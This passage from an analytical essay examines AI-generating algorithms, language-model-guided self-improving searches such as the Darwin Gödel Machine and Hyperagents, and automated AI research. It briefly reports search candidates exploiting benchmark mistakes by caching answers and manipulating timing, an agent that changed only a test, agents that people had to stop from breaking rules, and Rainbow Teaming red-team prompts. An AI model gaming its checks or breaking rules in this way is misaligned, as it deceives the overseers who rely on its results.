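A later DeepMind agent, AdA, also learned how to learn. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand, such as that when two objects come close together, they vanish and a third appears. AdA gets several tries at an unfamiliar task and remembers its earlier tries, but its weights don't change. It combines two of Clune's pillars, a learned way of learning and an automatic choice of training tasks, although people designed its architecture.

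On 30 new tasks designed by people, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players. It failed at a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

### Whether more compute keeps helping

AdA is the best evidence here of how an agent trained this way benefits from more compute. Its performance rose steadily as Bauer and colleagues enlarged its main network from 6 million to 265 million weights. Larger networks also gained more from task variety, doing better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million.

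However, progress had slowed for every size of network by the end of training, and the largest network was not always the best use of a given amount of compute. It also did worse than a network with 23 million weights unless it spent the first 4 billion steps learning partly from a smaller, already trained agent. Bauer and colleagues found that simple environments could limit the benefit of larger networks, so adding compute may also require making the environments more complex.

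AdA's longest training run lasted 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of game time. At 6 FLOP per weight per step, training its 353 million weights took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting the simulation. Grok 4's training used more than two million times as much, so neither the slowdown nor the gains show what would happen at the scale of today's largest runs.

Simulating richer worlds could take more compute than training the agents in them. Sempere estimated that running Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, about 30 times what training AdA's network took per second of play. The two would be equal for a network of about 11 billion weights. For very large networks, a world like Minecraft would therefore add little to the total compute, but a detailed physical simulation might still add a lot.

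Other players can also increase the computation the search needs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which chooses environments and opponents together because the most useful opponent in one environment may not be the most useful in another. With 1,000 environments and 100 opponents, there are 100,000 pairs, too many to test each thoroughly.

### Worlds made by language models and video models

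It is easy to produce novelty that isn't interesting. Clune points out that there are almost endless ways to set a robot's weights so that it immediately falls over. Filtering environments by difficulty removes many useless ones, but an environment can be new and learnable without being worth learning.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses language models to create training environments. One model proposes a task and writes the program for its environment, including the test for success. A model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones, based on what it has learned from human text about what interests people. This allows a much wider range of environments than changing the numbers that describe an obstacle course.

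Writing the programs needn't take much compute. A language model with 100 billion weights uses about 10^15 FLOP to write a 5,000-token program, so AdA's training compute would be enough to write about 200,000 of them. Training agents in all those environments would take far more compute than writing the programs. People on the manual path can use the same method to make training tasks for their own models.

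Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, is a neural network that generates a world from a text description, frame by frame, as a person or agent moves around in it. Nobody has to build the world or write a program for it, but a large network has to run for every frame, which probably takes much more computation than a simple game. At launch, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, whereas Bauer and colleagues trained a version of AdA that could keep adapting to a task for more than half an hour. An agent might also learn to exploit errors in how Genie 3 simulates the behavior of objects.

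### Principles or a hand-made curriculum

Clune hypothesized that general principles for creating good environments would be easier to find than a complete curriculum would be to build by hand. Some evidence supports this. Choosing tasks at the edge of an agent's ability worked for both walkers and XLand's players. In the Enhanced POET experiments, a hand-made curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in small steps did worse than POET. Given the same training budget, agents trained on it could solve early courses but fell well short on later ones.

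That curriculum was only a formula, though, so it would be fairer to compare POET with the hand-made reinforcement-learning environments that AI companies already pay for. People also did much of the work in POET and XLand, since they wrote the physics, chose the objects and decided what the program could reward. The experiments show that a simple principle can organise training within a world people have built, which is easier than creating all the worlds general AI might need.

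A narrow set of environments runs out of useful challenges, so Clune wanted to use neural networks that could, in theory, generate any environment. In an early test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from images generated by another network than from real ones. But Clune warned that searching so many possible environments might take too much compute, and suggested limiting the generator to worlds with realistic physics.

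### Whether the skills carry over to the real world

Clune replied that an AI-GA doesn't need to prepare its agents for the real world, because a general intelligence produced in simulation can learn about our world quickly, as a person would. This works only if the simulated worlds do produce general intelligence, and AdA's trouble with tools suggests that agents lack skills their training didn't cover.

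There is evidence that narrower skills can carry over from simulation to the real world. In 2019, OpenAI trained a network in simulations that became more varied as the network improved. The network then controlled a real robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. People had chosen the task and built the simulation to resemble the real hand.

The problem is smaller when the agent will work with text or software, because it can train in the same kind of environment it will be used in. In Rainbow Teaming, another method in Samvelyan's thesis, an evolutionary search generates varied prompts meant to make a language model produce harmful answers. These prompts are real inputs to the model, so nobody has to simulate a physical world. Samvelyan reports that the method helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

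### The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Edward Hughes, one of the leaders of the AdA project, and several colleagues made a stronger claim in a 2024 paper, "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence". They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Something is novel if the observer could not have predicted it from what came before, and learnable if studying more of the output makes the rest easier to predict. Random noise is not open-ended because studying it doesn't help the observer predict what comes next.

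They argue that superhuman AI would have to pass this test, since it would make discoveries that people couldn't predict but could learn from. They think training ever larger models on a fixed dataset won't be enough, because the system also has to seek out or generate new experience.

Even if they are right, superhuman AI might not come from an AI-GA. People could design a language model by hand and then let it run experiments or invent problems for itself, and the result could be open-ended too. Their argument is also about what superhuman AI requires, so we can't use it to estimate how much compute an open-ended search would need. In POET and AdA, such searches made progress for days or weeks, but the developers of both expected the limits of the simulated world to matter.

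## Search guided by language models

Most of an outer loop's compute usually goes to testing useless candidates. Random mutation produces many of them because it doesn't use what people know about the problem. In language-model-guided search, a pretrained language model reads the current design, often with a record of how it failed, and proposes a change. Several recent searches of this kind made large gains with a hundred candidates or fewer. But they depend on models that people designed and trained at great expense, so they may belong to the manual path as much as to Clune's.

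### How better proposals save compute

If a fraction p of proposals are improvements, a search has to test 1/p candidates on average to find one, so:

compute per improvement = (compute to propose a change + compute to test it) / p

Suppose one random mutation in 10,000 helps, but one in ten of a language model's proposals does. Finding a helpful change with the language model then takes a thousandth as many tests, on average. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that earlier self-improving programs had to search vast spaces of low-level code or network weights, and that language models greatly reduce the number of changes worth trying.

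How much compute language models save depends on how much each test takes, because writing the proposals also takes a lot. In Hyperagents, a recent system, writing each new version took about 330,000 tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP for a language model that uses 100 billion weights per token. AutoML-Zero could have tested billions of its tiny programs with that much compute, so random mutation suited it well. Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 42 GPU-hours, which takes more compute than such a proposal. Language models therefore help most when each test takes a lot of compute, as it would for an AI-GA.

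### One round of the search

Many current systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and others introduced in 2025. It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The search rewrites the scaffold and leaves the model alone. Hyperagents is an extended version, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe its loop:

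1. Start an archive containing one simple agent and its score.
2. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. Have the parent read its own code and the earlier test results, then write a changed version of itself.
4. Test the new version on a few tasks, and on the rest only if it does well enough.
5. Add the new version to the archive if it runs, even if it scores worse than its parent, and return to step 2.

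Weak versions stay in the archive because they may lead to better ones later, much as POET's walkers learned useful skills on other courses. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the last, the search made little progress.

A language model can use evidence from past failures to choose what to change, which random mutation can't do. In another system, described in *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the model compared 17 attempts by different agents to fix the same software bug. Six had succeeded, ten had submitted nothing and one had changed only a test. The model found that giving agents more retries hadn't reliably prevented empty submissions, and then that the parent's scaffold could end an attempt without checking whether the agent had produced a fix. The next version added that check and tried again if the fix was missing.

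*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why comparisons help. Suppose a task depends on eight parts of the scaffold, and one of them is faulty. After one failure, the fault could be in any of the eight. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only three of those parts, the fault must be in one of those three. The model is then more likely to work on the right part, which raises p even though the model is no better at repairing code.

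Using a language model to guide the search weakens two of Byrnes's arguments against automatic search. The model can read the full record of a test, so it gets far more than one bit of information from each one. It can also do the diagnosis and redesign that he expected to need programmers. His argument about time still applies, since a better proposal doesn't shorten a month-long test.

### What the searches cost and gained

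FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, had a language model write short functions for mathematical problems. One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid such that no three lie in a line. FunSearch generated about a million functions, which was practical because it could test each one quickly. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in 2025 and used stronger models to edit whole programs. It needed only thousands of proposals, and its tests could run for hours.

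| System | Candidates in a run | Cost of a run | Main gain | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | About a million | About $800 to $1,400 for a comparable experiment | Largest known set grew from 496 to 512 points | Language model, scorer and most of the program |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands | Not published | Multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices took 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Language models and scorer |
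| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | About $22,000 | From 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench | Language model, scorer and procedure for suggesting improvements |
| Hyperagents | 100 | 84 million tokens | From 0 to 71 per cent at predicting which papers conferences accept | Language models, scorer, tasks and choice of parents |
| Population-Centered Evolution | 20 | 1.9 billion tokens | From 52 to 72 per cent on SWE-bench | Language models, scorer and tasks |

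SWE-bench consists of bug reports from real software projects. Population-Centered Evolution is the system that Yan and colleagues built.

The gains in the table are not comparable with each other, but these searches produced far fewer candidates than the architecture searches, which trained 12,800 or 20,000 networks. They also used little compute. Processing 1.9 billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Much of the compute is used for testing. Hyperagents used 33 million tokens to write new versions and about 51 million to test them.

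These searches take little compute because the language model is already trained. They also change only the scaffold, where a missing check or a badly worded instruction can have a large effect. They therefore provide little evidence about how many candidates a search would have to try to design a new kind of learner.

Better underlying models have also raised scores more than some of the searches have. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50 per cent on SWE-bench after trying 80 candidates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yan and colleagues' starting agent, which used the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 52 per cent before any search. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7 per cent, while Yan and colleagues' starting agent scored 65.1 per cent. Their starting scaffold may also have been better, but newer models probably account for most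 of the difference.

Some reported gains combine the effects of the search and a stronger language model. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's score on SWE-bench from 20 to 71 per cent with 60 candidates, but they switched to a stronger model for the last third of the search. Their comparison with an approach like the Darwin Gödel Machine's is more informative, because both searches switched models on the same schedule and produced the same number of agents. That approach kept each line of descent separate and reached 56.7 per cent, while Weng and colleagues let two parent agents share what they had learned.

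Yan and colleagues then compared that method with their own under matched conditions. Their method reached 72.1 per cent, compared with 68.9 for the earlier one, and used 36 per cent fewer tokens because its agents finished tasks in fewer steps. A better search method can therefore save a good deal of compute even with the same language model.

Some of the scaffold improvements also carry over to other models. Yan and colleagues' evolved scaffold beat the original with each of seven models not used in its evolution. Liu and colleagues raised a fairly small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent without changing its weights. But a fixed test soon stops showing progress. In a longer run, Yan and colleagues' search solved all 60 of its Polyglot practice tasks by the second of 20 generations.

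### Letting the search rewrite itself

The original Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its task is programming and it also improves itself by programming. An agent that gets better at the task may therefore get better at improving itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry wouldn't have this effect. The procedure that determines what the agent should improve is also fixed, and people wrote it for coding.

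Hyperagents puts the part that performs the task and the part that proposes changes into one program and lets the agent edit both. It did about as well as the original on the Polyglot programming exercises, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, while the original went from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks other than programming. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward that would teach a simulated four-legged robot a new skill.

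| Method | Paper decisions, per cent correct | Robot reward, task score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without self-improvement | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and always answering "accept" would presumably have scored well above that. An existing hand-made reviewer scored 63 per cent. The most informative comparison is with the version that people had adapted to the tasks. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant, so it roughly matched the customised version without people having to adapt it.

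One of the features Hyperagents added to itself was a memory for lessons from earlier versions, including why a change failed, which random mutation does not record. In one run, it noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was more balanced. A later attempt to combine their strengths accepted 94 per cent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The agent recorded that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter rules for the next version.

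### Searches that improve how models learn

An AI-GA also has to improve the learner, and some newer systems do this for small models by editing their training code. The company Recursive reported its first results in June 2026 in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system proposes an idea, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses the next experiment, and it pursues many lines of research at once.

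| Benchmark | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Loss after five minutes of training on one GPU, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set loss | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Efficiency of 235 programs for AI chips, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoChat result is the most impressive test of search. Dozens of people working with hundreds of AI agents had set the previous record, and Recursive's solution trained to the same quality about 1.3 times as fast. When the system started from a plain transformer rather than an optimised one, it reduced the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than that group's record. Recursive acknowledges that this doesn't prove independent discovery, because the underlying language models may already have learned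 many of the methods in training.

The speedrun result is much smaller. People had cut the time from about 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds through 83 record-setting contributions, according to the count in talk slides from AI Engineer (2026). Each record cut the time by about 4 per cent on average, and Recursive's cut it by 2.8 per cent. Later gains are usually harder to find, so this is still a good result, but it is roughly what one more human record might have achieved.

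A search can also raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the test. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, this happened on all three benchmarks, especially with the chip programs. Some candidates stored earlier answers or manipulated the timing. Recursive made its automated checks stricter as the search went on, using feedback from people and AI. Such checks add work to a search, and they would be harder to write for general intelligence than for a program whose output and speed anyone can measure.

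### Ten thousand experiments for 60 steps

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger test that Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran on another version of the speedrun. The aim was to train a model with 124 million weights to a target loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimiser and related settings. Two coding agents, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, worked on this for about two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

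The search took nearly as many runs as Zoph and Le's architecture search and produced an improvement of 2 per cent, so language models don't always make a search small. Repairing an unfinished scaffold is much easier than improving a training method that experts have already refined. Few proposed changes to such a method help, and random variation can hide the ones that do.

Prime Intellect found that the agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. In a phase that required every idea to be new, they failed to improve on the baseline. Much of the agents' progress came from methods that people had recently published. Anthropic's agent found one of the most useful of these methods only because a restart prompted it to check for new human submissions.

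People also stepped in about 100 times, often just to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. In the first phase, Anthropic's agent spent about 22 hours idle after deciding it had run out of ideas. OpenAI's agent kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Prime Intellect's later comparison, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by humans was 2,600.

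| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

GPT-5.5 had also powered OpenAI's agent in the earlier test, where the agent reached 2,950 steps. That agent had much more time and many more chips, and the rules for accepting a result were different, but it could also read what people had submitted. The large difference in results suggests that human ideas contributed a lot to its earlier success.

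None of the 18 models came up with a fundamentally new method. Most had similar ideas, and the best models stood out by running better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the design had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. In terms of the formula, a stronger model improves the search partly by wasting fewer good proposals.

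### When there is no score to climb

The speedrun gives an agent an exact score for its work, which most research doesn't. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave each question to an AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

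The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They also abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day. When their own automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

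Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents' scaffold may also partly explain the poor result. Still, the result suggests that success on benchmarks with clear scores doesn't carry over easily to research that lacks clear scores. Clune's most ambitious pillar, inventing environments that lead to general intelligence, is such research, since nobody knows how to score an environment.

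### Clune from 2019 to Recursive

Clune's three pillars were the same in December 2022 as in 2019, according to the notes for TWIML AI's podcast interview *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022). But the notes also link to a project he had worked on at OpenAI, which trained an agent to play Minecraft from videos of people playing it. Starting from human behaviour was already a way to avoid repeating evolution.

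Later papers co-written by Clune give language models a larger role in the search. In OMNI-EPIC, language models generate the environments, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, they propose changes to the agents.

Clune co-founded Recursive, which is betting on this version of the idea. In an announcement by Amazon (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, called AI that recursively improves itself "the clearest path to superintelligence". Clune made a similar claim for AI-GAs in 2019, but the method has changed a great deal. Recursive's search starts from language models trained on human discoveries, most of which Clune had wanted the search to do without.

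### Rivals of the manual path or products of it

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents depend on a language model, but they don't automate any of Clune's three pillars for that model. Recursive's system changes the architecture and the learning algorithm, but it does so for small models and on tasks that people chose. Zhang and colleagues leave the automatic generation of new tasks to future work.

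These systems are therefore mostly products of the manual path, judging by who makes the design choices. Their language models come from that path, and people wrote the scoring programs. EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, similarly depended on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules, as Ren and colleagues explain. Today's searches automate more of this work, but Prime Intellect's staff still had to stop its agents from focusing too narrowly on one method.

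However, where the first model came from may not matter. If a language model ran a search that redesigned the whole training process, including the tasks, and the resulting system became general AI, the search would fit Clune's definition of an AI-GA, which allows for some building blocks that people found by hand.

It would be odd to say that an AI system produced by search guided by language models had overtaken hand-designed AI. The idea that one approach could overtake the other assumes that they improve separately, but better hand-designed models now make the search better. Search can also improve hand-designed models, because any developer who learns of a better optimiser found by search can use it. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, which reduced their total training time by 1 per cent.

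Search guided by language models favors the laboratories with the best models, which can run the best searches and also have the most chips for experiments. A separate AI-GA project would have to rent both the models and the chips, or find a much better search method. If search guided by language models does lead to general AI, it may well happen inside a company that has been following the manual path.

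### Whether the gains compound

A search that improves itself could speed up with every round. In a small test of this in Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues used agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks to produce agents that grade solutions to difficult maths problems. The part that proposes changes stayed fixed. After 50 rounds, the experienced agents had produced graders that were 63 per cent accurate, while the original agent's graders typically scored zero. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave 62 per cent, so the search had learned something general about how to make improvements.

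The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test. When both kinds of agent could improve themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 64 per cent and the original ones 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience sped up the search at first but didn't clearly improve the final result. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

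Economic models describe what would happen if AI systems took over all the research on AI algorithms. In a 2025 Forethought report on a possible "software intelligence explosion", Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the outcome depend largely on a number r. It is the number of times that algorithms double in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If the research AI systems do each year rises in proportion to the efficiency of their algorithms, and compute isn't a constraint, then:

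time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. A thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, then takes 3.1 years if r is 1.2, 5 years if r is 1, and 12.3 years if r is 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r was slightly above 1, but they were uncertain enough that it could be below 1.

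Experiments also need compute, which better algorithms don't directly supply. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI researchers, with a fixed number of chips, lets them do only 41 per cent more research. The exponent in the formula becomes 1/r − 0.5. Even if r is 1.2, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes 17.5 years. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

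Better algorithms can relieve this shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That works only if small experiments are good enough, and the data on whether compute can replace researchers don't show whether they are.

Kirgis and colleagues mention that other kinds of work, such as collecting data from real-world experiments, could also limit progress. They cite Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can become. If AI made 80 per cent of research a hundred times faster and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would be only 4.8 times faster.

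The speedruns suggest that both compute and judgement matter. In Prime Intellect's first test, 14,000 H200-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed would come to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The agents used 23.9 billion tokens, which would take at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP for models that use 100 billion weights per token. On those assumptions, the experiments used at least four times as much compute as the agents did. But in the later comparison, Fable 5 and Opus 5 still did better than the other models when all of them had the same number of experiments, so a better researcher can get more from the same chips.

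Returns also diminished within a single run. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following 7.7 days. Any fixed benchmark eventually runs out of improvements, so the slowdown doesn't rule out acceleration in AI research as a whole, but it isn't evidence for it either.

Recursive expects to need a lot of compute. In July 2026 it signed a multiyear $410 million contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In the announcement, an AWS executive said self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", because every experiment leads to another. AWS profits from that demand, but the demand would also follow from the economic models if compute turns out to be the limiting factor.

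At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the whole sum would rent about 20,000 H100s for a year, which would provide roughly 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is enough for about 100 million experiments of the size Prime Intellect ran. If testing each idea meant training a model with as much compute as GPT-3, it would be enough for about 800 tests. A single training run as large as Grok 4's would need twice as much.
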